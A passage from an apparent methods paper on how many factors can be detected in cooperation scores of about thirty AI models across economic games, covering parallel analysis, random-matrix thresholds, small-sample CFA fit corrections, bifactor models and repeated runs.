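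1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Make a random table with the same number of AI models and games. Either draw independent normal scores, or take the real table and shuffle each column separately, so that every game keeps its scores but they go to different AI models.
3. Compute and sort the eigenvalues of the random table, then repeat with a few thousand more tables.
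4. Find the 95th percentile of the largest random eigenvalues, of the second-largest, and so on.
5. Compare the real eigenvalues with these percentiles in order, and stop at the first one that falls short. The number that passed is the number of factors to keep.

Horn used the average random eigenvalue instead of the 95th percentile. Bollmann, Heene and colleagues (2015), in *What can the Real World do for simulation studies*, chose the percentile because earlier work had found that using the average tends to keep slightly too many factors. Shuffling suits cooperation rates better than drawing normal scores, because it preserves any clustering of scores near 0 or 1.

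For 10 games and 30 AI models, the largest eigenvalue of random data averages about 2.1, and its 95th percentile is about 2.5. These figures come from the Tracy-Widom distribution, which describes this eigenvalue, and include a small adjustment for using correlations. Saccenti and Timmerman (2017), in *Considering Horn's parallel analysis from a random matrix theory point of view*, report that the distribution is accurate for covariance matrices with as few as five rows and columns. They also show that, for the first eigenvalue, parallel analysis is a proper statistical test, equivalent to one based on that distribution.

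The researcher can reject the hypothesis that the scores are mutually independent if the first eigenvalue exceeds the threshold. Thirty AI models are often enough for this. If ten games all correlate at 0.1, the first sample eigenvalue averages about 2.4, close to the threshold. If they correlate at 0.2, it averages about 3.1 and usually exceeds the threshold. Correlations between games in people ranged from 0.05 to 0.31, so a study of this size could detect a general factor about as strong as the human one, though it could not estimate the loadings well.

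The first eigenvalue can also pass for other reasons. If five games correlate with one another at 0.5 and the other five are unrelated to anything, the largest population eigenvalue is 3, although the factor covers only half the games. One faulty AI model can also make it pass. In the previous section's example, a model that misread the rules produced a correlation of 0.35 between two otherwise unrelated games. If it misread all ten games in the same way, the first eigenvalue would be about 1 + 9 × 0.35 = 4.2. Shuffling doesn't prevent this, because it scatters that model's extreme scores over different rows, which removes the pattern from the random tables but not from the real one.

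Shuffling also treats the AI models as interchangeable. If several of them are versions of the same model, correlations due to their shared ancestry count as evidence of a factor.

### Two factors that look like one

Suppose ten games measure two factors, five games each. One factor might be willingness to contribute to a group and the other fairness in dividing money. The factors correlate at 0.7, and every game loads √0.5 on its own factor, so each communality is 0.5. Two games that measure the same factor then correlate at 0.5, and two that measure different factors correlate at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

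The largest eigenvalue corresponds to the sum of all ten scores and is 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.75. The second corresponds to the difference between the two groups of games and is 1 + 4 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.35 = 1.25. The remaining eight are 0.5 each, which brings the total to 10.

Sampling error raises the second eigenvalue too. If a factor's population eigenvalue is $\alpha$ times the noise variance, its sample eigenvalue in large tables is close to

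$$\alpha + \frac{p}{N}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}$$

times the noise variance, a formula given in *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (2008). Here the noise variance is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 2.5, so the expected second eigenvalue is 0.5 × (2.5 + 0.56) = 1.53. A correction for small samples lowers this to about 1.4.

The second eigenvalue of random data averages about 1.7, and its 95th percentile is about 1.9. Sample eigenvalues of this kind vary by about 0.3 between samples, so the second factor's eigenvalue would exceed the 95th percentile in fewer than one sample in ten. The study would need roughly 300 AI models to have an even chance of detecting the second factor this way.

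If the ten games measured one factor, with the same loadings of √0.5, the second eigenvalue would average about 1.0 and would almost never pass. Finding one factor is therefore very weak evidence that there is one rather than two, because a researcher would find one in nearly every sample if there is one and in more than nine samples out of ten if there are two.

How often this happens depends on how strongly the two factors correlate.

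| Correlation between the factors | Second population eigenvalue | Expected second eigenvalue, N = 30 | Result of parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.25 | 2.2–2.5 | usually two factors |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.8–2.0 | either |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.4–1.5 | usually one factor |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | no separate eigenvalue | almost always one factor |

The lower figure in each range includes the small-sample correction. Weakly related factors are much easier to separate, but researchers looking for a general cooperative factor expect the different kinds of cooperation to be strongly related.

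Parallel analysis misses the second factor because it compares the real data with random scores that contain too much noise. The random scores have a variance of 1, all of it noise, while only half the variance in the real data is noise. The upper edge for eigenvalues from noise of variance 0.5 is 1.24, so an eigenvalue of 1.5 stands out from the noise in the real data.

Shuffling the real scores does not solve this. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, explains that shuffling turns the factors into noise, so a strong factor raises the estimated noise level and can hide a weaker one, an effect he calls "shadowing". In his simulation with 500 units and 300 variables, the method found both factors until one was about four times as strong as the other, and consistently found only one once the ratio reached about six. By his rough rule, a factor is at risk of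 being hidden when its share of the total strength of all factors falls below about $1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{p}$. This threshold is 0.10 for his simulation but 0.50 for 30 AI models and 10 games. The second factor in the example has a share of 0.30, so it is at risk.

Dobriban and Art Owen later proposed a remedy in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), which includes a version that removes each factor it finds before testing for the next. But the versions most people use still have the problem. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes existing forms of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals.

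These results seem to conflict with older simulations. *Deterministic parallel analysis* cites evidence that about 65 per cent of parallel analysis's errors were overestimates. One reason is that comparing eigenvalues in order can also cause overestimates. When a real factor has the largest eigenvalue, the largest chance eigenvalue ranks second, so the researcher compares it with only the second-largest random eigenvalue. Saccenti and Timmerman simulated one real component and kept the noise variance at 1 regardless of the component's strength. Parallel analysis wrongly kept a second component in up to half of the samples. With three strong components, it wrongly kept a fourth in every sample under some conditions.

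In a correlation matrix, however, the total variance is fixed, so a stronger factor leaves less variance for noise. In the ten-game example, this matters more than the change of place. With one true factor, the second eigenvalue averages 1.0, far below the average of 1.7 for random data.

Saccenti and Timmerman also analyzed a real 24-item questionnaire on the social participation of 590 pupils with special needs. A model with a general factor and four narrower factors fitted the data adequately, and many researchers expect a similar structure for cooperation. Parallel analysis found three factors when it compared the data with random scores and two when it compared them with shuffled scores. It therefore missed some of the narrower factors, even with almost twenty times as many units as a study of 30 AI models.

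### The detection threshold

Some factors are too weak for any method that looks for separate eigenvalues. In 2005, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that there is a sharp boundary in large tables. A factor leaves an eigenvalue separate from the noise only if its population eigenvalue, divided by the noise variance, exceeds

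$$1 + \sqrt{p/N}$$

When a factor's population eigenvalue is below this boundary, the largest sample eigenvalue settles at the Marchenko-Pastur edge and varies as it would if the factor did not exist. When the population eigenvalue is above the boundary, the largest sample eigenvalue moves beyond the edge, to the value given by the formula in the two-factor example. With 10 games and 30 AI models, the boundary is 1.58.

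For a general factor with equal loadings, this boundary corresponds to an average correlation among the games of about $1/\sqrt{pN}$. The exact figure is 0.055 for 10 games and 0.029 for 38. The weakest human correlation between games, 0.05, would be just below the boundary with ten games. Adding games raises the eigenvalue boundary, but a general factor's eigenvalue grows faster, which gives large sets of games an advantage as long as the new games also load on the factor.

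The same calculation gives the highest correlation at which two kinds of cooperation can still be told apart. In the two-factor example, the second population eigenvalue must exceed 0.5 × 1.58 = 0.79, which happens only if the factors correlate below about 0.88. With 50 AI models the limit rises only to 0.91. If willingness to contribute and fairness correlated at 0.95, the eigenvalues would not reveal that there were two factors.

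Baik and colleagues proved their theorem for complex-valued data and conjectured that the same boundary holds for real-valued data. Saccenti and Timmerman report that Baik and Silverstein proved, in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, that a factor above the boundary separates in real-valued data too. Both results describe what happens as the numbers of units and variables grow without limit at a fixed ratio. At N = 30 the boundary is not sharp. Sample eigenvalues vary by several tenths, so a factor just above the boundary looks much like one just below it.

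The threshold is therefore more useful for ruling a study out than for planning one. A study below it has almost no prospect of finding the factor, but being above it guarantees very little with samples this small. The threshold implies that N must exceed $p/(\alpha-1)^2$. For the second factor in the example, this is 10/2.25 = 4.4, so five AI models would be enough, but parallel analysis needs about 300 for an even chance of finding the factor.

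### Other criteria

Several methods adjust the comparison after each factor. One is the empirical Kaiser criterion, which Johan Braeken and Marcel van Assen introduced in 2017. Its threshold is the Marchenko-Pastur edge multiplied by the average variance left per remaining eigenvalue, with a minimum of 1. In the two-factor example, the first sample eigenvalue is about 4.9, which leaves 5.1 for the other nine. The threshold for the second is then 5.1/9 × 2.49 = 1.4.

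Saccenti and Timmerman recommend a similar procedure that estimates the noise from the remaining eigenvalues and then applies the Tracy-Widom distribution. The statistician Iain Johnstone proposed it in 2001 for covariances. Saccenti and Timmerman say no satisfactory version exists for correlations, so the procedure's figure in the table below is only a rough guide.

| Rule | Threshold for the second eigenvalue, two factors | Threshold for the second eigenvalue, one factor |
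|---|---|---|
| Keep eigenvalues above 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Parallel analysis, average | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Parallel analysis, 95th percentile | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Empirical Kaiser criterion | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Tracy-Widom with estimated noise | 1.45 | 1.2 |
| *Average second eigenvalue in the sample* | *1.4–1.5* | *1.0* |

When there are two factors, the adjusted thresholds lie close to the average second eigenvalue, so these methods would find the second factor in roughly half of the samples and report only one factor in the rest. Parallel analysis finds the second factor much less often here.

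Wayne Velicer proposed the minimum average partial criterion in 1976. To apply it, the researcher removes the first principal component from the scores, computes the correlations that remain between the games, and averages their squares. The researcher then repeats the calculation with the first two components removed, then the first three, and so on. The average falls as long as the components capture what the games share, and rises once they start to capture what is specific to a few games. The criterion selects the number of components that gives the lowest average, without using an eigenvalue threshold.

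In the population of the two-factor example, the average squared correlation is 0.179 before any component is removed, 0.033 after one is removed and 0.028 after two. It then rises to around 0.05. The criterion correctly indicates two factors, but the difference between removing one component and removing two is only 0.005. With 30 AI models, chance adds about 0.035 to each squared correlation, and this amount varies enough from sample to sample to hide a difference this small.

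The Hull method selects the number of factors beyond which extra parameters improve fit only slightly. Saccenti and Timmerman cite a 2011 simulation in which it identified the number of major factors better than parallel analysis did. Comparison data, a method by John Ruscio and Brendan Roche, simulates populations with one factor, two factors and so on, each built to resemble the real scores. It adds factors until one more no longer brings the simulated eigenvalues noticeably closer to the real ones. The resemblance to the real scores makes the method attractive for cooperation rates with lopsided distributions, but the simulated populations still have to be built from correlations calculated from 30 AI models.

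Published success rates are a weak guide to samples this small. Dobriban found that parallel analysis detected a single strong factor almost without error in samples of 10 to 100 with 1,000 variables, and reports the same result with 10 variables. Parallel analysis did much worse with three variables. In Saccenti and Timmerman's simulations with five variables per factor and very small minor influences, it found the correct number of factors almost every time, except in samples of 50, the smallest they tried. The main factors in those simulations were also uncorrelated, which makes the correct number easier to find.

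The choice of simulated population can matter as much as the choice of method. Bollmann and colleagues based their simulations on real data from a personality inventory taken by 11,724 people and an intelligence test taken by 1,352. They compared parallel analysis, minimum average partial and two criteria based on model fit, in samples of 100 to 1,000. When they added small correlations that the factors did not explain, the ranking of the methods changed completely. Scores on games that share a prompt format or a payoff scheme probably have such correlations, so the method that performs best in simulations without them may not be the best one for these games.

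### The dispute over the likelihood ratio test

The likelihood ratio test is a more formal check of whether one factor is enough. The researcher fits a one-factor model by maximum likelihood and measures how much worse it reproduces the correlations than an unrestricted matrix does. If the model is correct and the sample is large, this measure follows a chi-square distribution, which has 35 degrees of freedom for ten games. A value above 49.8 rejects one factor at the 5 per cent level. The researcher then adds factors one at a time until the test no longer rejects the model. Confirmatory analysis uses the same kind of test for structures fixed in advance.

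Geweke and Singleton (1980), in *Interpreting the likelihood ratio statistic in factor models when sample size is small*, used simulations to check the chi-square approximation. It seemed adequate from about 30 units upward when the test's mathematical conditions held, but misleading at every sample size they tried when the conditions failed. Fitting more factors than exist breaks these conditions. If there is only one factor, the data cannot determine the loadings on a second, and *A Note on Likelihood Ratio Tests for Models with Latent Variables* (2020) discusses why the usual theory can then fail. He, Wang and Xu, in *A Note on the Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Exploratory Factor Analysis*, note that the approximation also often fails when there are many variables (here, games) relative to the sample size.

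Researchers disagreed more sharply about the test's power, the probability that it rejects a model with too few factors. Schönemann's 1981 paper *Power as a function of communality in factor analysis* responded to a report that the test "has considerable power even when the sample size is only 10," and showed that power depends on the communalities. The simulation behind the report had used an average communality far above any in John French's review of twenty years of factor-analytic studies. With more realistic communalities, power barely exceeded the 5 per cent error rate at N = 30 and was still poor at N = 100.

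Both findings can be true, because they are about different data. The test's power depends heavily on the communalities, as an approximate calculation for the two factors correlated at 0.7 shows. With communalities of 0.5 and 30 AI models, the test rejects a single factor in about 40 per cent of samples, much more often than parallel analysis does. With communalities of 0.25, it does so in about 9 per cent of samples, and in only about 24 per cent even with 100 AI models. If AI models were no more consistent across games than people are, a non-significant test with 30 of them would be almost no evidence for a single factor.

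TIBCO's *Example 3*, part of the documentation for a statistics program, also points out that the test rewards researchers who hope to find few factors for running a study with low power. Researchers who hope to find one general cooperative factor have this incentive. They can guard against it by simulating populations with two strongly related factors before collecting any data, using the planned games and number of AI models, and reporting how often the chosen method finds both.

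## Confirmatory factor analysis with fewer than fifty cases

The simplest structure to test with confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) is a single cooperative factor that accounts for all the correlations among ten games. Ten scores have 10 variances and 45 covariances, which give the model 55 numbers to fit. It has 20 free parameters because each game has a loading and a unique variance, and the factor's variance is fixed at 1. That leaves 35 degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways the model can fail to fit the data.

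### Fitting the model

The usual method is maximum likelihood. The program tries values for the 20 parameters, works out the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that they imply, and compares it with the sample covariance matrix $S$. It looks for the values that minimize

$$F = \mathrm{tr}(S\Sigma^{-1}) - \ln|S\Sigma^{-1}| - p$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and the vertical bars mean the determinant. $F$ is 0 if the two matrices match exactly and grows as they diverge. Multiplying it by $N-1$ gives the chi-square statistic, which averages 35 in large samples if the model is true and the scores are normal.

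Maximum likelihood does not work on a table with at least as many games as AI models, because some weighted sum of the games then has no variance in the sample. The determinant of $S$ is therefore 0, and its logarithm is undefined. Deng, Yang and Marcoulides (2018), in *Structural Equation Modeling With Many Variables*, add that the calculation is unstable even when the determinant is close to 0, and may need hundreds of iterations.

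Yuan and Chan's remedy adds $p/N$, the number of variables divided by the number of cases, to every diagonal entry of the sample covariance matrix $S$. For 38 games and 25 AI models, this adds 1.52, which is more than each standardized score's original variance of 1. The covariances stay the same, and the method later subtracts the added amount from the unique variances. This makes it possible to estimate the loadings, but the chi-square statistic needs a further adjustment, which again relies on large-sample theory.

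### How a true model comes to look wrong

Researchers rarely rely on chi-square alone. They usually also report two indices calculated from it. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom:

$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\max(\chi^2 - df,\ 0)}{N \times df}}$$

The comparative fit index (CFI), which *Comparative fit indexes in structural models* (1990) introduced, measures how much better the model fits than a baseline in which all the games are unrelated. As long as both chi-squares exceed their degrees of freedom and the baseline fits worse, it is

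$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_{\text{model}} - df_{\text{model}}}{\chi^2_{\text{baseline}} - df_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Shi, DiStefano and colleagues write in *Evaluating SEM Model Fit with Small Degrees of Freedom* that the most common cutoffs for good fit are an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and a CFI of at least 0.95.

Both indices subtract the degrees of freedom because that is what chi-square should average when the model is true. In small samples it averages more. The statistician Maurice Bartlett worked out a multiplier that brings the average back down. For a model with $k$ factors in which all loadings are free, it is

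$$b = 1 - \frac{2p + 4k + 5}{6(N-1)}$$

For ten games, one factor and 30 AI models, $b$ is 1 − 29/174 = 0.83. A one-factor model that is exactly true therefore has an expected chi-square of about 35/0.83 = 42. That gives an RMSEA of √(7/1,050) = 0.08, which most researchers would call mediocre.

The table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes. The indices are calculated at the average chi-square, and every model in the table is exactly true.

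| N | Average chi-square (should be 35) | True models rejected at the 5 per cent level | RMSEA | CFI, all loadings 0.5 | CFI, all loadings 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47 | 37% | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 42 | 21% | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 39 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 37 | 8% | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With 30 AI models, about 60 per cent of samples from a true one-factor population would miss the RMSEA cutoff of 0.06. The CFI also depends on the loadings. When games correlate weakly, a baseline model with no correlations fits almost as well as the one-factor model. The same chi-square excess of 7 over the degrees of freedom is then a larger share of the baseline's excess, which lowers the CFI more.

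The test rejects correct models more often when they have more variables. Deng and colleagues cite a simulation with 90 variables in which it rejected the correct model every time, even with 200 units.

Using fewer games does not help. With four games the model has only 2 degrees of freedom, and the RMSEA becomes erratic because its formula divides by that number. At N = 30, a true model would have an RMSEA above 0.15 in about 22 per cent of samples with four games, compared with 6 per cent with ten. Shi and colleagues cite advice from David Kenny and others not to compute the RMSEA for such models, especially in small samples. They prefer the CFI and the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR), which is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one the model predicts. The usual cutoff for the SRMR is 0.08. For a true one-factor model of ten games at N = 30, the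 SRMR would be about 0.05 if all loadings are 0.8 but about 0.11 if they are 0.5, so weak loadings can push it past the cutoff even when the model is true.

### Corrections to chi-square

Multiplying the observed chi-square by Bartlett's $b$ brings its average close to 35, but Bartlett derived this multiplier for exploratory models. In 1975, A. J. Swain proposed one that applies to any confirmatory model because it depends only on the number of variables, the degrees of freedom and the sample size. For ten games, one factor and 30 AI models, Swain's multiplier is 0.85, which would reduce the average from 42 to about 36. Ke-Hai Yuan's *Fit Indices Versus Test Statistics* (2005) points out that few test statistics follow a chi-square distribution in practice. Yuan adapted Bartlett's formula to confirmatory models with several factors, and with one factor his multiplier equals Bartlett's. A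 later version uses a multiplier derived from simulations and works reasonably well with at least 50 units and at least twice as many units as variables.

*R function swain* (Boomsma and Herzog, 2013) illustrates Swain's correction with an example of 50 units and 25 variables. The multiplier of 0.80 reduces the model's chi-square from 400 to 322 on 265 degrees of freedom. The RMSEA falls from 0.102 to 0.066, and the CFI rises from 0.83 to 0.93. The correction applies to the model's chi-square but not the baseline's. Simulations support it when there are at least two units per free parameter, so for a factor model with 20 free parameters, a study of 40 AI models would be large enough but a study of 30 would not.

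Jackson, Voth and Frey (2013), in *A Note on Sample Size and Solution Propriety*, tested Swain's correction on models with 3 to 16 factors. For three factors with twelve indicators each, the ordinary test rejected the true model in 36 per cent of samples, averaged over sample sizes of 100 and more, and the corrected test rejected it in 6 per cent. With six such factors, the correction lowered the rejection rate from 75 to 25 per cent, which is still too high.

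For the test that there are no factors, He and colleagues proved that the chi-square approximation becomes exact only if $p^2/N$ shrinks toward 0, or $p^3/N^2$ with Bartlett's correction. With ten games ($p$) and 30 AI models ($N$), these ratios are 3.3 and 1.1. But the proof does not establish how small the ratios must be in practice. If scores are normally distributed, the exact mean of the test statistic in this case is 53.0, compared with 45 under the chi-square approximation. Bartlett's correction brings the mean to 45.4, so it works well here despite the large ratio.

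Skewed scores are a more serious problem. Jorgensen, in *Small-N correction for chi^2 test statistic*, documents software for all four corrections and warns that they assume normal data and may not work well with severely non-normal data. Cooperation rates that pile up near 0 or 1 are severely non-normal.

Even a perfect correction would fix only the average of the chi-square statistic, which would still vary from sample to sample. With 30 AI models, a correct factor model would have an RMSEA above 0.06 in about 30 per cent of samples. If the corrected chi-square were exactly 35, equal to its degrees of freedom, the RMSEA would be 0, but its 90 per cent confidence interval would extend to 0.13. A study could report that result as perfect fit, although it would also be compatible with poor fit.

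### Power to detect a wrong model

In 1996, Robert MacCallum, Michael Browne and Hazuki Sugawara proposed choosing the sample size by the RMSEA a study should be able to detect. The researcher sets a value that counts as close fit, such as 0.05, and a worse value, such as 0.08, and finds the sample size that gives the test 80 per cent power to distinguish them. TIBCO applies the method to ten variables and gets 279 units for a one-factor model and 332 for a two-factor model. The same calculation for 30 AI models gives a power of about 12 per cent. Testing against perfect fit instead of close fit raises the power only to about 19 per cent.

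An RMSEA target also has a weakness, because RMSEA depends on the communalities. In the earlier example, ten games measure two factors correlated at 0.7. With loadings of √0.5, a one-factor model has a population RMSEA of 0.12. If every loading is 0.5, the RMSEA is only 0.048, so the wrong model would pass as a close fit even with unlimited data. In a sample of 30 AI models, a correct one-factor model would usually have a higher RMSEA than 0.048.

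### Impossible estimates and minimum samples

Sometimes the program finds no stable solution, or finds an impossible one. The most common impossible result is a negative unique variance, known as a Heywood case after the statistician H. B. Heywood. This is the same as a communality above 1. In the Norwegian example, the squared loading of 1.44 would mean a unique variance of −0.44. With 30 AI models and only three games that load 0.5, chance errors in the correlations can easily produce a Heywood case.

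Some programs prevent this by holding unique variances at 0 or above. The output then looks normal, but a unique variance of 0 means that one game measures the factor perfectly, so the "general cooperative factor" is just that game's score.

More games per factor make such failures less likely. Marsh et al. (1998), in *Is More Ever Too Much*, ran 35,000 simulated analyses with 50 to 1,000 units and 2 to 12 indicators per factor. At every sample size, more indicators meant fewer improper solutions and more accurate estimates, although the true model looked worse on the chi-square test. Improper solutions fitted about as well as proper ones, so good fit doesn't show that the estimates are possible. The other estimates in improper solutions were similar to those in proper ones, which suggests that one Heywood case need not discredit the rest of the loadings. Koran (2020), in *Indicators per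 Factor in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, later found that adding indicators helps only up to a point, partly because of the bias in chi-square.

Jackson and colleagues considered both concerns when setting their minimum sample sizes. They generated normal data with factors that correlated at 0.3 and with all loadings at either 0.4 or 0.8, and tried samples of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. They counted convergence as satisfactory if they needed no more than 1,100 attempts to get 1,000 proper solutions, a failure rate of at most about 9 per cent. The minimums in the last column also require that the ordinary or the Swain-corrected test reject the true model about 5 per cent of the time.

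| Indicators per factor (three factors) | Loadings | N for satisfactory convergence | N for convergence and an accurate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 25 | 200 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 50 | 200 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 25 | 100 |

The large steps between the sample sizes explain some of the unevenness in the last column. The program started each search from the true parameter values, which nobody has in a real study, so convergence rates in practice are probably lower.

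One condition closely resembles a study of AI models with many games. It had 25 units and 36 indicators, six for each of six factors, and a small addition to the diagonal made $S$ usable. With loadings of 0.8, proper solutions were easy to obtain, but the chi-square test rejected the true model in every sample. The average RMSEA was 0.285 and the average CFI was 0.33. Swain's correction improved these to 0.126 and 0.87, which are still outside the usual cutoffs, so a researcher who had specified the correct structure for 36 games would have concluded that it was wrong.

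The best-known sample-size figures for a single factor come from Wolf et al. (2013), who looked for the smallest sample that gave adequate power, little bias and proper solutions. Their minimums ranged from 30 to 460, depending on the statistical model. *Measurement equivalence of child feeding and eating measures*, which used these figures for its own planning, reports that one factor with loadings of 0.5 needed 190 units with three or four indicators and 90 with six or eight. A sample of thirty AI models is at the bottom of the range, so it is enough only for simple factor models with high loadings.

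### One factor against its rivals

A one-factor model's good fit is weak evidence of a general factor unless other plausible models fit worse. Suppose a study has twelve games, four about contributing to a group, four about trust and four about dividing money. Researchers commonly compare four models.

| Model | Structure | Free parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | Every game loads on one cooperative factor | 24 | 54 |
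| Correlated factors | One factor for each kind of game, free to correlate | 27 | 51 |
| Higher-order | One factor for each kind of game, and a general factor that explains their correlations | 27 | 51 |
| Bifactor | Every game loads on a general factor and separately on a group factor for its kind | 36 | 42 |

Fixing the structure in advance helps most when the researcher is choosing between one factor and several. In the earlier example with ten games, two factors correlated at 0.7 and communalities of 0.5, the general likelihood ratio test rejected a single factor in about 40 per cent of samples of 30. That test's power is spread over all 35 degrees of freedom. If the researcher specifies beforehand which five games belong to each factor, the one-factor and two-factor models differ by a single parameter, the correlation between the factors. Comparing their chi-squares then detects the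 second factor in about 96 per cent of samples.

| Correlation between the two factors | Second factor detected, communalities 0.25 | Second factor detected, communalities 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | over 99% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 34% |

These figures come from large-sample formulas, so they are rough for 30 AI models. They also hold only if the researcher chose the grouping without using the data. Ten games can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the best-fitting split will often look significant by chance. The data will probably match the difficult cells of the table, where the factors are strongly correlated and communalities are low.

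No sample size can separate the correlated-factors model from the higher-order model in the twelve-game study. The three factors have three correlations among them, and the higher-order model has three loadings on the general factor to reproduce those correlations. Unless the correlations require impossible loadings, the two models imply exactly the same covariance matrix. A study would need at least four kinds of games before the higher-order model could fit worse than the correlated-factors model.

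In a higher-order model, the general factor affects a game only through the factor for its kind of game. So if one trust game is twice as closely related to the general factor as another, it must also be twice as closely related to what is specific to trust. The bifactor model removes this restriction by giving each game one loading for its relation to all the games and another for its extra relation to games of its own kind. This adds nine parameters, for a total of 36, which is more than the number of AI models in a study of 30.

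The bifactor model's extra freedom lets it fit correlations that have nothing to do with cooperation. Suppose one game of each kind has unusually long instructions, and some AI models lose track of long instructions. Those three games will correlate more than the other factor models predict. The bifactor model can fit much of this extra correlation by raising the three games' general loadings. Its fit improves, but its general factor then partly measures how well AI models handle long instructions.

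Fit indices only partly allow for this. *The Ethical Use of Fit Indices in Structural Equation Modeling* notes that the CFI and RMSEA are biased in favor of bifactor models. Both adjust for the number of parameters, but Bonifay, Cai and colleagues explain that two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the range of data they can fit, and that the more flexible model gets better fit statistics whether or not it is true. Their example is psychopathology, where many researchers have adopted a theory of one general factor, usually in bifactor form.

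There is little evidence on how bifactor models behave with 30 units. *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?* reports failed convergence and Heywood cases in a simulation, but its "small" sample size is 100. If a bifactor model fits better than a correlated-factors model in a study of 30 AI models, that is therefore weak evidence for a general factor. The evidence would be stronger if the researcher also simulated data from the correlated-factors model and showed that the bifactor model seldom fits those data better.

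### Equal loadings, composites and factor scores

A researcher can reduce the model to 11 free parameters, with 44 degrees of freedom, by assuming that all ten games load equally on the factor. This makes the estimate much more precise, because all 45 correlations are used to estimate one loading. If the true loadings are 0.5 and there are 30 AI models, the interval for the common loading runs from about 0.34 to 0.62, compared with 0.17 to 0.73 at best for an individual loading.

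*Recovery of Weak Factor Loadings When Adding the Mean Structure* simulated one-factor models and found that an ordinary CFA recovered weak loadings poorly, especially with 100 cases, the smallest sample. Recovery was best when the analysis also used the items' average scores and assumed that all items were measured in the same units. That assumption would be hard to justify for a table that mixes cooperation rates with amounts of money sent.

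Assuming equal loadings can hide games that do not measure the factor. If five games load 0.7 on a factor and the other five do not load at all, the average correlation is 0.11 and the common loading is estimated at about 0.33, so a factor that covers half the games would look like a weak general factor. A chi-square comparison with the unrestricted model may detect a difference this large, but it will usually miss smaller ones. If five loadings are 0.6 and five are 0.4, it would detect the difference in only about one sample in six. The assumption is therefore suitable for estimating the average strength of a general factor, but it cannot show which games measure that factor.

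Another simplification is to average several games into one indicator, which psychometricians call a parcel. Sterba (2019) cites surveys in which 17 to 63 per cent of applications used parcels. Four games that each load 0.5 on the factor make a parcel that loads 0.76, and the higher communality makes the analysis more stable. But the gain is partly illusory, since parcels contain no information that the separate games lacked. In the simulations by Marsh et al., analyses of twelve separate indicators behaved somewhat better than analyses of parcels made from them.

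Composites can also create a general factor. If the same twelve games have loadings of √0.5 on three factors that correlate at only 0.3, averaging the four games of each kind gives three composites that correlate at 0.24, which corresponds to a loading of 0.49 on a general factor. If each composite instead contains one game of each kind, the four resulting composites all correlate at 0.62. They fit a single factor perfectly, with loadings of 0.78, because mixing the kinds averages away the differences between them.

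Even when there is only one factor, the results depend on which items go into which composite. Sterba and Rights (2016) describe research in which fit, standard errors and estimates varied meaningfully with this allocation, including when all items loaded equally. Twelve games can form four composites of three in 15,400 ways, and a researcher could pick the most favorable one without realizing it. A study that uses composites should therefore either fix the allocation beforehand or report results across many allocations.

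Factor score regression splits the analysis into steps. The researcher fits a small factor model to each kind of game, computes every AI model's score on each factor, and then correlates the scores with each other or with other variables, such as AI model size. Each step has few parameters, so the method is attractive for small samples. However, it assumes that the separate factor models are correct and does not test whether a trust game also belongs with the contribution games.

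The scores also contain error, which weakens their correlations. If two factors correlate at 0.7 and each is measured by four games with loadings of 0.5, the reliability of each set of scores is 0.57 and the scores correlate at only 0.40. Dividing by the reliability recovers 0.7, provided the reliability is known. With 30 AI models, a reliability estimate one standard error too low would be 0.41, and the corrected correlation of 0.97 would suggest one general factor. An estimate one standard error too high would be 0.68, and the corrected correlation of 0.59 would suggest two kinds of cooperation.

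## Repeated runs, related AI models and the effective sample size

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that would appear again if the researcher repeated the measurement. It is easier to raise with AI models than with people, because an AI model in a new conversation has no memory of the last one. In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown worked out how much averaging repeated measurements raises reliability. If a single run has reliability $r$, the average of $n$ runs has reliability

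$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If a single run has a reliability of 0.30, the average of ten runs has a reliability of 3/3.7 = 0.81. The formula works because averaging $n$ runs keeps the stable variance and divides the chance variance by $n$.

Averaging repeated runs keeps all stable variance, including variance from behavior specific to one game. Suppose that in a single run, 15 per cent of each game's variance comes from a general factor, 15 per cent from stable behavior specific to that game, and 70 per cent from chance.

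| Runs per game | Reliability | Communality | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The first ten runs bring most of the benefit, and no number of runs can raise the communality above 0.50. A researcher can measure an AI model's standing on the factor better by spreading the runs over many games. With 100 runs per AI model, the general factor would account for 65 per cent of the variance in the average score with two games, 87 per cent with ten and 94 per cent with fifty.

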